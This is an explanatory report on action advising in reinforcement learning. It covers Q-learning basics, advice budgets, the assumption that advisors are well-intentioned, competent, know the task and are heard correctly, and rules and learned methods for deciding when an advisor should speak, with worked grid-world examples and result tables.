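# Action advising in reinforcement learning: how advisors and learners share information, and why most work assumes a well-intentioned advisor

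## How one agent advises another while it learns

Action advising is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. While one agent (the learner) practises, another (the advisor) suggests what to do next. Each suggestion names one action for the learner's current situation. Many papers call the pair "student" and "teacher". The learner is usually a program or a robot. The advisor may be a program that has already mastered the task, a person, or a second learner that is further along. Most research assumes that the advisor means well.

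### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a robot is on a four-by-four grid of squares with a charger in one corner. The square it stands on is its state, and in each state it has four actions: up, down, left and right. After every move it receives a number called the reward: +10 for reaching the charger, which ends the attempt (an episode), and −0.1 for any other move, so longer routes earn less. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) used the same two figures for navigation on a larger grid. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the robot's task is to find one that earns as much reward as possible over the whole episode. It starts with no information about where the charger is.

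Many learning algorithms use Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking that action there and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. The robot can leave each of fifteen squares in four directions, so a table of 60 numbers can hold all its Q-values. Once those numbers are right, the robot's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

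An algorithm known as Q-learning corrects one entry of the table after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the move led to, and the "max" term is the highest Q-value in that state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry shifts towards the new evidence, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Mesto and Cruz set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.9.

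Suppose every entry starts at zero and the robot, standing just left of the charger, moves right. The reward is 10 and the episode ends, so there is no future value to add. The entry goes from 0 to 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1. In a later episode, the robot moves right from one square further back. It receives −0.1 but lands on a square whose best Q-value is now 1, so the entry for that move becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.08. Information about the charger has moved back by one square. The correct values for the two entries are 10 and 8.9, and it takes 22 such visits for the first entry to pass 9.

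The robot gets evidence only about moves it makes. If it always took the highest-rated action, it could settle on the first route that worked and never find a shorter one. Learners therefore explore, commonly by following the "ε-greedy" rule, under which they take a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. Mesto and Cruz started ε at 0.2 and reduced it to 0.01.

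### One round of advising

The robot now has an advisor that knows the floor and an advice budget of 20, meaning that the advisor may give advice at most 20 times. When the robot reaches a square, either the advisor, which is watching, decides to give advice or the robot requests it. *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts methods by which side starts the exchange. The advisor consults its own policy for that square and sends "right", and the robot moves right. The robot receives its reward from the environment, not from the advisor, and updates its entry for that square and action exactly as it would after a move of its own choosing. The budget falls to 19.

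Mesto and Cruz's learner takes the advised action if there is one. Otherwise, it takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value the rest of the time. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) give the advisor a limited budget. The advisor can recommend an action or stay silent until the budget runs out, after which it must stay silent. They also assume that the learner always follows the advice.

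Advice changes which action the learner takes, and so which table entry gets updated, but it is not part of the update formula. The update still depends on the reward the learner receives. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, could therefore treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration" and add it to standard algorithms with little change. Q-learning suits this well because it can learn from actions it did not choose. Its "max" term uses the best next action, regardless of who picked the current one. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes Q-learning as "exploration insensitive", meaning that the Q-values converge to the correct ones however the agent behaves, as long as it tries every action in every state often enough.

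If a robot stores its value estimates in a table and tries every action often enough, good advice should change how fast it learns but not what it finally learns, and experience should eventually correct the effects of bad advice. But trying every action often enough can take a very long time, and a robot that obeyed an endless stream of advice would never try the alternatives. A finite advice budget at least guarantees that the robot eventually chooses its own actions.

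The learner can also fail to benefit from this kind of luck, depending on the starting values in its table. Suppose the entries are all zero and the advisor says "right" on a square far from the charger. The updated entry is 0 + 0.1 × (−0.1 + 0 − 0) = −0.01. The other three actions on that square are still at 0, so on its next visit the robot prefers one of them to the advised move. If every entry had started at −5, the same step would give −5 + 0.1 × (−0.1 − 4.5 + 5) = −4.96, which is higher than the other three, so the robot would repeat the advised move. Torrey and Taylor observed this effect and gave their learners pessimistic starting values so that they would keep following the advice. This works well with a good advisor, but a learner with low starting values will repeat a poor suggestion just as readily.

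### What the two sides must share

An advisor can suggest actions to a learner even if the two represent the world differently. For example, a robot that works from camera images could follow the advice "move right" from an advisor that works from map coordinates. Torrey and Taylor chose action advice because it requires "only a common action set". In some of their 2013 experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man, one agent described the maze with 16 measured features and the other with 7. Fachantidis and colleagues go further and call action the only prominent unit of knowledge that software, machines and living things can all pass to one another. Their example is a video game hint system, which can suggest a move to a human player but can't transfer its Q-values.

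The advisor has to know what state the learner is in, either by watching it or by receiving its observations, and the advice has to arrive in time to be useful. Fachantidis and colleagues list a common language for actions and timely, noiseless delivery as separate problems, then set both aside to study what to advise and when.

Advice that only names an action, such as "right", includes no reason or degree of confidence. A learner with no other information cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one until it receives rewards.

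### Why advise at all

An agent learning alone needs many trials. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, found that unaided learners needed between 400 and 800 episodes to learn Pac-Man. Their advisors could give at most 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played episode. Learning can be slow even in far simpler tasks. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes tabular Q-learners that trained for one to two million steps on getting from a start square to a goal. Training took this long partly because, in the main runs, the learning rate was 0.0001 and the learners moved entirely at random, but a learner without information also has to begin by moving at random.

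Trials can do damage as well as take time. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) includes a simulation on a grid with a cliff, where learners that moved at random more often scored worse because they fell off more often. A simulated fall only lowers a score, but Da Silva and colleagues point to robots, which are expensive and fragile, and to medical treatment, where every exploratory action affects a patient. In medicine, they suggest, older rule-based systems with a reasonably safe record could act as advisors. The thesis *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes the purpose of advising as speeding up a novice by reducing the exploration it has to do.

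Torrey and Taylor limited advice with a budget mainly because a human learner would have limited patience and attention. They added that some settings restrict communication, and that too much advice from an advisor very different from the learner could hold the learner back. Da Silva and colleagues also mention bandwidth and battery power. When the advisor is a large language model, every call takes time, money and energy. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) instruct such a model to name a single permitted action and allow at most 60 calls per episode.

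### Advice and other kinds of instruction

Advice is one of several ways to help a learner. Da Silva and colleagues use "instruction" only for information that reaches the learner during training, concerns the task, is in a form the learner can interpret, and does not require detailed knowledge of the learner's internal workings. Advice, demonstrations and scores all meet that definition.

A person might demonstrate a route to the robot by steering it the whole way with a joystick, or by walking the route while the robot watches. A demonstration supplies many actions in a row, in states that the demonstrator chose, whereas advice is given for the state that the learner has reached. The distinction is not sharp, and Da Silva and colleagues remark that a demonstration could be seen as very dense action advice. Taylor and colleagues distinguish the two by the learner's aim. A learner that works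 from demonstrations typically tries to copy the demonstrator, but an advised learner still tries to maximise the reward from its environment, so it can outperform its advisor.

A score is a judgement of what the learner has just done, such as when a person presses one button for "good" and another for "bad". Da Silva and colleagues consider this the least demanding kind of instruction for a human to give, since the person only has to watch and judge. But because the score comes after the action, it can only teach the robot not to drive down the stairs again, whereas advice could have stopped it the first time.

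The remaining option is to copy the advisor's 60 numbers into the robot's table. Where this is possible, it is hard to beat. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, used learners that copied all of the advisor's Q-values as the upper bound for their advising methods. Copying requires both sides to store what they have learned in the same form. Oliveira and Nunes (2005), in *Learning by Exchanging Advice*, also warn that the numbers fit the advisor's own circumstances, so even a small difference in the learner's situation can make them useless, and copying them can destroy what the learner had already learned.

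### Where the idea came from

In the early 1990s several researchers let Q-learning agents watch one another, take lessons from an expert trainer, or swap records of past episodes. Jeffery Clouse's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), introduced the exchange that action advising still uses. As Oliveira and Nunes describe it, a learner asked another agent for a suggestion and then carried it out. Clouse treated a learner as unsure when its Q-values for the available actions were close together, so no action stood out.

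*On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2002) extended the exchange to a group of peers that were all still learning. Four agents, each running a different learning algorithm, controlled the traffic lights at separate simulated crossings. When an agent's current score fell below a set fraction (usually 80%) of the best score any peer had announced, it sent that peer a description of its traffic and received a recommended share of green time. In 30 preliminary trials, weak agents often climbed quickly to near the level of the best one, but clear gains in the final result were rarer than Nunes and Oliveira had expected. Advice also did harm without any ill will, because some agents had earned high scores without ever meeting heavy traffic and then advised others on it. The harm was greater because this advice came with an expert's score.

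Torrey and Taylor's 2013 paper introduced a budget for advice. A trained advisor with a fixed policy watches a beginner and can give advice in at most n states. The advisor decides when to give it, whereas in Clouse's scheme the learner asked for help. Torrey and Taylor kept Clouse's gap between Q-values but computed it from the advisor's finished table instead of the learner's. A wide gap marks a state in which the choice of action matters, so they used it to decide where the advisor should give its n pieces of advice.

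## What advising methods assume about the advisor, and why

Torrey and Taylor's advisor had already learned Pac-Man before it began advising, and its only purpose was to raise the learner's score. Most later methods kept this kind of advisor. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual advisor as an experienced agent that has trained on the same or a related task and advises a novice to help it learn quickly.

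That description makes four assumptions, which this report together calls the cooperative assumption: the advisor means to help, it is competent, it knows the learner's task, and the learner receives its advice correctly. Any of the four can fail while the others hold, as when a well-meaning advisor is wrong or an expert lies.

### The advisor means to help

Da Silva and colleagues include goodwill in their definition of instruction: information counts only if the advisor communicates it "with the intention of accelerating learning". An observer can check their other conditions, such as whether a message concerns the task or arrives during training, but can't determine the advisor's intention from the message. An advisor that wants a robot to reach its charger and one that wants it to fall down the stairs could both tell it "right".

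Taken literally, the definition excludes sabotage, because a message meant to slow the learner down would not count as an instruction. Da Silva and colleagues read it more loosely. They list robustness to malicious instructions from a compromised agent among the challenges of real applications, which they say the literature has only partly addressed and sometimes neglected.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, review a wider family of methods, in which a learner uses outside information of any kind. They give the source of that information a single objective, to help the agent reach its goal faster. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) describes Torrey and Taylor's framework in similar terms. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that other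 advising methods consider only benign and cooperative agents, except for an earlier study of their own with malicious ones. Surveys of the period give much the same picture, which supports their claim even though authors tend to stress how new their own work is.

### The advisor is competent

Da Silva and colleagues assume the advisor is competent at the learner's task, though not necessarily better than the learner at every moment. Bignold and colleagues are stricter, saying that the approach usually needs an expert. According to the thesis *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, how well the transfer works depends on the quality of the expert's policy.

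Some methods check the advisor's competence instead of assuming it. In a 2017 scheme by Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, which *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises, all the agents in a team start from scratch and no expert is designated in advance. Each agent counts how often it has visited a state and uses the count to decide whether it knows enough to advise there. A check like this would have stopped Nunes and Oliveira's traffic-light agents from advising on heavy traffic they had never experienced. But the count measures only experience, and an agent can visit a state many times and still repeat the same mistake there.

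Skill at the task is not quite the right thing to check either, because a skilled advisor can still give bad advice. An advisor normally recommends the action with the highest Q-value in its own table, and Fachantidis and colleagues point out that this value is accurate only if the learner then continues as the advisor would, which a beginner will not do. Suppose the shortest route to the charger runs for three squares along the top of a staircase, and a safe route takes two more moves. For an advisor that never makes a random move, the short route is better by 0.2 points (leaving discounting aside). A learner that moves at random 20% of the time has a 5% chance of stepping over the edge on each of those squares, and so about a 14% chance of falling on each trip. If the learner loses 10 points for a fall, it loses 1.4 points on average in order to save 0.2. The short route is therefore bad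 advice for this learner, even from an advisor that knows the floor perfectly. Fachantidis and colleagues prefer an advisor whose suggestions are good on average, whatever the learner does next.

### The advisor knows the learner's task

Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023) state this premise most directly in *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*. They write that earlier work assumes the advisor and the learner face the same task, so the best policy for one is also the best for the other. Da Silva and colleagues use the premise to limit their subject, since they see no reason to reuse what a different agent learned for a completely unrelated task. Campbell and colleagues relax the premise by having an advisor that has learned one Atari game advise a learner that is practising another. They still assume that the learner always obeys, and that the advisor's early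 suggestions are better than the learner's own choices because a new learner acts almost at random.

A task includes its reward as well as its map. Bignold and colleagues note that when a learner has to balance several goals, an outside source may favour one of them and upset the balance. An advisor that cares only about speed could send the robot across a carpet its owner wants it to avoid. The task can also change after the advisor has learned it, so information that was correct at first may no longer be the best available. If somebody moves the charger, an advisor that knows only the old floor plan will send the robot to the charger's old location.

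### The learner hears the advisor correctly

Most of the work that Da Silva and colleagues surveyed assumes that advisors always answer when asked and that their answers arrive intact. A faulty channel could lose or corrupt a request or an answer, but in 2020 Da Silva and colleagues knew of no method that explicitly dealt with this. Most of the surveyed work also assumes that the advisor and learner already share a protocol for asking and answering. Bignold and colleagues assume the same in their framework, in which the agent knows that advice is coming, what it means and how to use it.

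Delay alone can make correct advice wrong. If a person calls "right" but the robot moves one square before the word arrives, the robot applies the advice to a square it wasn't meant for. Bignold and colleagues describe late human advice as one of the common ways correct information becomes incorrect.

Learners can also misinterpret advice. Najar and Chetouani (2020) report in *Reinforcement learning with human advice* that in most systems the designer decides beforehand which action each word or gesture stands for. This requires programming skill for every new task and prevents people from using their own signals. In *A Systematic Review on Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Agent Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025), Marques, Farias and colleagues still list robust communication and compatible ways of representing knowledge as unsolved problems.

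### Reasons that authors state

Da Silva and Costa (2019), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, are the most explicit about why a designer might assume that agents are well-intentioned. They write that fully cooperative algorithms assume benevolent agents, which will never purposely hamper the system. They concede that this assumption does not suit every application, but observe that such algorithms are widely used, especially where a single owner builds the whole system.

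Common ownership is a good reason to assume good intentions in a closed system. A company that programs all the robots in its own warehouse has little reason to fear that one will deliberately mislead another. But common ownership doesn't make an advisor competent, and it protects the learner only while the owner controls the advisor, which is no longer the case once someone hacks it. Some of the uses researchers hope for also lack a common owner. Da Silva and colleagues, for example, look forward to robots from different manufacturers sharing a space and instructing one another.

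The designer of a team task can also assume that advisors are benevolent because the agents share a goal. This reverses Da Silva and Costa's argument, which goes from benevolence to a common goal. If every agent receives the same reward, an advisor that lowers the learner's reward by 5 points also lowers its own by 5, so it gains nothing by misleading the learner.

The argument fails when agents have different rewards. Da Silva and Costa warn that one agent may then hamper another, consciously or not. Ye and colleagues illustrate their method with robots that search a building for victims. If each robot earned points only for the victims it reached first, it would benefit from sending a rival to an empty room, and might also benefit from saying nothing. In Ye and colleagues' scheme, each robot has one communication budget for both asking and advising, so every answer it gives leaves it with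 one fewer question to ask. That trade makes sense for a team with a shared reward, but a robot with a separate reward would do better to keep its budget for itself. Even when the reward is fully shared and every agent has reason to be honest, a team of beginners may have no useful advice to give.

Da Silva and Costa call faster learning the main goal of reusing knowledge. If a researcher wants to know how much time advice can save, it makes sense to start with an advisor whose advice is useful. But the result doesn't help someone decide whether to connect a robot to an advisor of unknown quality, because the experimenter chose a useful advisor in advance.

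### Reasons that the experiments suggest

Two further reasons are inferences from how researchers set up their studies, and none of the researchers cited here uses them to defend the assumption.

The easiest way to obtain an advisor is to train one agent on a task, stop its learning, and let it advise a second agent on the same task. Such an advisor is competent, shares the learner's task, and has no goal of its own that could make it ill-intentioned. This would explain why Campbell and colleagues found the same-task premise throughout earlier work. The staircase example shows one way in which that premise can still fail. However, advice is least necessary when the trained advisor and the learner share a design and a task, because the learner could simply copy the advisor's Q-values. It is most useful between agents that differ, where a trained copy is not available.

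The other inferred reason is that learners that keep exploring should recover from bad advice. In principle, this is true for a Q-learner if it keeps trying every action and the advice only influences which actions it takes (Najar and Chetouani call this "decision biasing").

A robot can take a long time to recover from bad advice. Suppose the charger is in the top right corner of the four-by-four grid, and an advisor says "down" whenever the robot stands just left of the charger. The robot goes down, right and up, reaching the charger in three moves instead of one. After many episodes, its entry for "down" is correct at 7.91, while its entry for "right", which it has never tried, is still 0. If the advice then stops, the robot tries "right" about once in 400 visits to that square, given four actions and the final exploration rate of 0.01 that Mesto and Cruz used. With a learning rate of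 0.1, it needs 15 tries before the entry for "right" overtakes 7.91. Undoing this one persistent piece of bad advice therefore takes about 6,000 visits.

Recovery may be harder still for learners that store their values in a neural network instead of a table. Da Silva and Costa discuss two studies from 2016 in which reusing trained networks greatly helped learning, but they add that the same results suggest it might be harder to recover from negative transfer, in which outside knowledge leaves a learner worse off than it would have been alone. A learner that must obey every suggestion, like the one in Campbell and colleagues' method, cannot recover by exploring while the advice continues. This is one reason their advisor gives advice less often as training goes on. Sometimes the learner cannot recover at all. Bignold and colleagues worry about an advisor that repeatedly steers the agent into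 unsafe states, and a robot that falls down the stairs may be unable to continue training.

The recovery argument is therefore good for a simulated learner with a small table, limited advice and plenty of time. It is weak for a physical robot, or when the advice is meant to save time, as it nearly always is.

### How surveys treat trust and reliability

Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of judging advice to a framework that Hayes-Roth and colleagues proposed in 1980 and 1981. In this framework, a system receives advice, converts it into an internal form, makes it usable, adds it to what the system knows, and judges its value. Najar and Chetouani observe that later work often merges the last three steps, and they group these steps under the term "shaping". When the steps are merged, a designer can build a complete advice-taking system without deciding how it will tell good advice from bad.

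They do report some tests with faulty advice. A 2013 system by Grizou and colleagues was tested with wrong feedback, and Najar's own 2020 system was tested with various error rates in both feedback and instructions. But they say nobody has systematically studied inconsistent advice in the narrower case where a learner is only working out what the advice means, and not yet using it to learn a task. In that case, the advice serves as the standard of correctness.

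Da Silva and colleagues find a wider gap. They say most work assumes that all instructions are reliable and goes straight to using them. Their table of ten challenges in the field cites representative work where they had any to cite. Five challenges have no citations, including choosing an advisor, receiving its message and deciding whether to believe it. They call estimating a new advisor's trustworthiness an open question, and stress that the problem arises even with a benevolent advisor, which may have a worse policy than the learner in some states.

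The only remedy Da Silva and colleagues knew of was a confidence function, which gives a number for how well an agent expects to do in a given state. One such number is a visit count, the number of times the agent has been in that state. If the learner's number is higher than the advisor's, the learner can ignore the advice. This is a reasonable filter for advice from honest peers, but it offers much less protection against a dishonest peer, which can lie about its confidence as well as about the best action. Da Silva and colleagues suggest research on a trust framework for estimating the quality of instruction, and on explanations that the learner could examine along with the advice.

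Bignold and colleagues report that methods commonly assume all outside information is accurate, and they argue that it is incorrect to assume such information will always be useful. Their examples include a trainer who sets out to sabotage the agent, but most involve no ill will: rules that omit an exception, noise in a microphone, or advice that helps at first and then keeps the learner from the best policy. Citing a 2018 study by Cruz and colleagues, they add that even a very small amount of wrong advice can do serious damage. The source may verify its own advice, but they consider the learner, or a store that keeps past advice for the learner, better suited to checking it. Such a store lets the learner estimate how accurate and consistent a person has been and discount that person's advice accordingly.

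Having several advisors makes the problem harder, and Bignold and colleagues mostly raise questions about it, such as how an agent could measure its trust in each source and what it should do when sources disagree. Crowdsourcing adds anonymous advisors, some of them possibly malicious. Their review mentions one remedy besides the confidence function, an algorithm that adjusts the learner's policy and still reaches the best policy when the advice is misleading. Ye and colleagues' earlier work on malicious agents is another. There were therefore slightly more remedies than the 2020 survey suggests, but very few for a field that had existed since the 1990s.

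The 2025 thesis mainly describes progress in relaxing the assumption that the advisor is competent. It reports that recent methods no longer require an optimal advisor and instead measure when the learner needs help. Confidence estimates reduce redundant advice and allow the learner to outperform its advisor. These gains are useful, but the learner still depends on an advisor that wants it to succeed.

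### Five kinds of advisor

A learner that follows bad advice sees only a low reward. It can't tell from the reward which part of the cooperative assumption failed, though the right response depends on which part did. In Mesto and Cruz's 2025 experiments, advisors gave the best action with a set probability and a deliberately wrong one otherwise. This is convenient for studying how often an advisor errs, but a malicious advisor would also choose where to err. On a twenty-step route that passes the stairs once, an advisor that is wrong at random 5% of the time gives bad advice at the stairs on one trip in twenty. An advisor that lies only at the stairs is also right 95% of the time, but it gives bad advice there on every trip.

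Competence makes a friendly advisor more useful and a malicious one more dangerous, because a competent advisor can identify which squares matter. For all five kinds of advisor in the table, whether the learner receives the advice depends on the channel and the timing, not on the advisor's character.

| Advisor | Means to help | Competent | Knows the learner's task | Heard correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
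| Competent and helpful: an expert on the same floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the channel |
| Honest but weak: a fellow beginner | Yes | **No**, at least in some states | Yes | Depends on the channel |
| Trained for another task: an expert on a different floor | Yes | Yes, at its own task | **No**, or only in part | Depends on the channel |
| Self-interested: a rescue robot with its own score | **Only when helping serves its own goal** | Usually | Usually | Depends on the channel |
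| Malicious: a hacked robot | **No** | Often | Often | Depends on the channel |

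## Deciding when the advisor should speak

Even a competent, well-intentioned advisor has to decide when to use a limited budget of advice. If it can give advice 20 times and the robot takes thousands of steps while learning, the advisor must stay silent at almost every step. Torrey and Taylor doubted that anyone could calculate the best use of a budget except in the simplest tasks, so in 2013 they proposed and tested four rules of thumb. Other researchers have since trained advisors to decide when to speak. Such an advisor needs its own reward, which determines what it tries to achieve.

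### Four rules for spending a budget

The four rules differ only in when the advisor speaks. It always recommends the action its own finished policy would take.

Under early advising, the advisor speaks in every state until the budget runs out, on the grounds that a learner needs the most help when it knows least. An advisor with a budget of 20 would use it all on the robot's first 20 moves, which might cover the same few squares repeatedly. Taylor and colleagues later added a variant called alternate advising, in which the advisor speaks only on every m-th step, so the learner sees more of its surroundings before the advice stops.

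Under importance advising, the advisor first computes the gap between its own highest and lowest Q-values in the current state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The advisor speaks only if this number, the state importance, is at least a chosen threshold t. If t is zero, the rule is the same as early advising. The rule suits tasks in which a few moves decide the result. For example, Taylor and colleagues used a fight from the game StarCraft in which a soldier that shoots from behind a barrier can finish with about 20 points, while one that walks up to its enemy dies and finishes with about −15.

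Mistake correcting also requires the learner to announce the action it intends to take. The advisor speaks only if the state passes the threshold and the announced action differs from the advisor's choice. The advisor no longer tells the learner to do what it was about to do anyway, but the learner has to send a message at every step. Torrey and Taylor treated this rule as an upper bound for the others. Fachantidis and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to expect a human player in a fast game to announce each move beforehand.

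In predictive advising, the advisor predicts the learner's next action instead of being told it. To do this, after each episode it trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, on the states and actions it has just watched. If the prediction is wrong, the advisor may correct a mistake the learner was not going to make, or stay silent before a real one. The learner is hard to predict because its policy keeps changing, it sometimes acts at random, and it may perceive the state differently from the advisor.

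### How state importance can mislead

Suppose a robot in a corridor has three actions, and the advisor's Q-values on three squares are as follows.

| Square | Forward | Left | Right | I(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Junction | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Beside the stairs | 8.0 | 7.9 | −2.0 | 10.0 |

With a threshold of 5, the advisor is silent on the open floor and speaks on the other two squares. The square beside the stairs gets the highest score only because turning right there is terrible. If the robot has a sensor that stops it from driving over edges, it will never turn right there, so it chooses between actions worth 8.0 and 7.9. Advice there gains at most 0.1, whereas advice at the junction gains 5 or 6 if the robot was about to go the wrong way. An advisor with no information about the sensor would use some of its budget beside the stairs for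 almost no gain. The high score would be justified if the robot had no such sensor and still acted almost at random.

Mistake correcting only partly solves this problem. If the robot announces "left" beside the stairs, its choice differs from the advisor's and the state passes the threshold, so the advisor uses up a piece of advice to gain 0.1. A better measure is the gap in value between the best action and the one the learner would take. For "left", that gap is 0.1 beside the stairs and 5 at the junction.

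Taylor and colleagues noticed in 2014 that subtracting the lowest value from the highest doesn't reflect how the other values are spread. They proposed using either the variance of the Q-values or their average distance from the mean instead. The average distance gives less weight to extreme values and makes the threshold easier to set. But neither measure solves the stairs problem. A square whose Q-values are 8, 3 and −2 has the same I(s) of 10 as the square beside the stairs. The variance is 22.0 beside the stairs and 16.7 on the other square, and the average distances are 4.4 and 3.3. Unlike I(s), both measures distinguish the two squares, but both are higher for the one with a single terrible action. The same happens with four actions, the most that Pac-Man offers. All these measures use only the advisor's Q-values, so they can't reflect what the learner would do.

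### What the rules achieved

Torrey and Taylor tested the four rules on Mountain Car and Pac-Man. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. It can accelerate in either direction or not at all, and it loses a point per step until it reaches the top or 500 steps have passed. In their version of Pac-Man, random play earns about 250 points and a perfect score is 5,600. The budget was 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man and 100 in Mountain Car, where a well-played episode takes more than 100 steps.

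They first trained agents alone, with different learning algorithms and different descriptions of the state, and made the best agent of each type an advisor. Each learning curve averaged at least 30 trials. Every few episodes they paused training and scored the learner without advice or exploration, so the scores measured only what the learner knew. They then compared the areas under the learning curves, which mainly capture how fast each learner improved. For the three rules with a threshold, they tried ten values and reported the best one. This gives those rules some advantage over early advising, which has no threshold to tune.

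In Pac-Man, learners that described the maze with 16 features eventually averaged about 2,600 points, while those that used a more carefully designed set of 7 features averaged about 3,800. When the advisor and learner both used the 16 features, all four advising rules beat learning alone. Mistake correcting and predictive advising tied for first, followed by importance advising and then early advising. When both used the 7 features, every rule except early advising gave a significant benefit.

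The best time to give advice depended on the learner and the advising method. Advisors of 16-feature learners did best when they gave most of their advice in the first 10 episodes. When both agents used 7 features, the best advisors spread their advice over 20 episodes under importance advising, 60 under predictive advising and 100 under mistake correcting.

Advice also helped when the advisor and learner used different features to represent the maze. A 7-feature advisor helped a 16-feature learner under every rule. The weaker 16-feature advisor helped a 7-feature learner only under mistake correcting and predictive advising, and the learner went on to outscore it. Early and importance advising made no significant difference in that pairing, and advice did no harm in any pairing. The weaker advisors did best when they used their advice budget quickly, before the learners surpassed them. Once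 a learner is better than its advisor, a disagreement is no longer good evidence that the learner is wrong.

Predictive advising depended on how well the advisor could predict the learner. Accuracy was 79% to 86% in most of the Pac-Man experiments, but it fell to 61% when a 7-feature advisor watched a 16-feature learner, and predictive advising then did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, accuracy was only about 50%, against 33% for guessing among three actions. Torrey and Taylor suspected that the classifier had too few examples, since each episode supplied 150 to 500 and there were 1,024 to 2,048 features. Adding older examples might not have helped, because they would reflect how the learner used to behave. In three of the four Mountain Car comparisons, predictive advising was statistically no better than early advising. Mistake correcting and importance advising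 kept small advantages. Advice worked just as well when the two agents divided the hill into grids of different fineness.

In all these experiments, Torrey and Taylor gave learners pessimistic starting Q-values to make them repeat advised moves. With optimistic values, a learner might not return to the first recommended move until the advisor had used up its advice budget. The measured gains therefore depend on the learner's starting Q-values as well as on when the advisor spoke.

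The rules are still in use. In 2025 the thesis *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* described early advice, mistake correction and predictive advising as ways to choose when to advise, alongside methods based on visit counts, confidence and performance. *When and What to Teach* (2026) applies a form of mistake correction to whole tasks on websites. The learner first attempts each task alone. If it fails, the system decides whether to spend part of the budget on an advisor. If the advisor then completes the task, the learner can train on the failed and successful attempts together. Because the system waits for a failure, the learner doesn't have to announce its actions in advance and the advisor doesn't have to predict them, but the scheme would not suit a robot near a staircase, which could fall before it received any advice.

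Shihab and colleagues (2026) reverse the prediction by using a model to predict the advisor's answer before a costly call, so their system can estimate whether the answer would justify the call.

### Advisors that learn when to speak

A fixed threshold needs tuning for each learner. Fachantidis and colleagues found that the best threshold for mistake correcting was 100 for one type of Pac-Man learner and 200 for the other. They also point out that an advisor with a fixed threshold may use all its advice on early states that barely pass it and have none left for more important states later.

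Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng had already trained an advisor by reinforcement learning in *Teacher-Student Framework* (2014), and reported that it beat Torrey and Taylor's rules in Mountain Car. As Fachantidis and colleagues describe the method, the advisor's state consists of the learner's state, its announced action, the remaining budget and the current episode number. The advisor can either advise or stay silent. Its reward is an altered version of the learner's reward, with a bonus when the learner reaches the goal quickly. That bonus was designed for Mountain Car and would have to change for another task.

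In 2017 Fachantidis and colleagues treated advising as a separate learning problem and looked for a reward that would work in any task. They assumed the learner always obeys, so the advisor effectively controls the learner when it speaks and leaves the learner to control itself when it stays silent. They compared this to an operator who can steer a partly autonomous robot only a limited number of times and has to work out which states most need human control.

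Their algorithm, Q-Teaching, gives the advisor a second set of Q-values, which rate speaking and silence instead of moves in the game. The advisor's state contains the features of the game, the remaining budget, the learner's episode number, and whether the current state resulted from advice. It can also include the learner's announced action. The advisor chooses between naming its best action and saying nothing. Silence earns zero, and speaking earns

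r = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, â)

where a\* is the advised action, â is the action it replaces, and both values come from the advisor's Q-values for the game. One version of the algorithm assumes that the learner would have taken the worst action, so the reward is simply the state importance I(s). In the corridor, this advisor would earn 10 for speaking beside the stairs and 6 at the junction, so it has the same weakness as importance advising. The other version uses the announced action and would pay only 0.1 beside the stairs if the robot intended to go left.

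Ideally, Fachantidis and colleagues would measure these gaps with the Q-values that the learner will have when it finishes learning. Those values don't exist during training, so Q-Teaching uses the advisor's instead. This assumes that what is good for the advisor is good for the learner. The assumption can fail when the advisor can distinguish two states that look identical to the learner. Advice that depends on the difference may be excellent in each state, but the learner could not keep following it without the advisor.

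Training an advisor also takes much longer than training a learner, because each advisor episode, called a session, covers many learner episodes. A Q-Teaching session ends when the budget runs out or the learner has had time to converge. Fachantidis and colleagues trained the learning advisors for 500 sessions, then compared them in Pac-Man with the fixed rules. The table shows the learner's average score over 1,000 training episodes in these 2017 experiments.

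| Method | Learner announces its action | 16-feature learner | 7-feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Q-Teaching, reward uses the worst action | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Q-Teaching, reward uses the worst action | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
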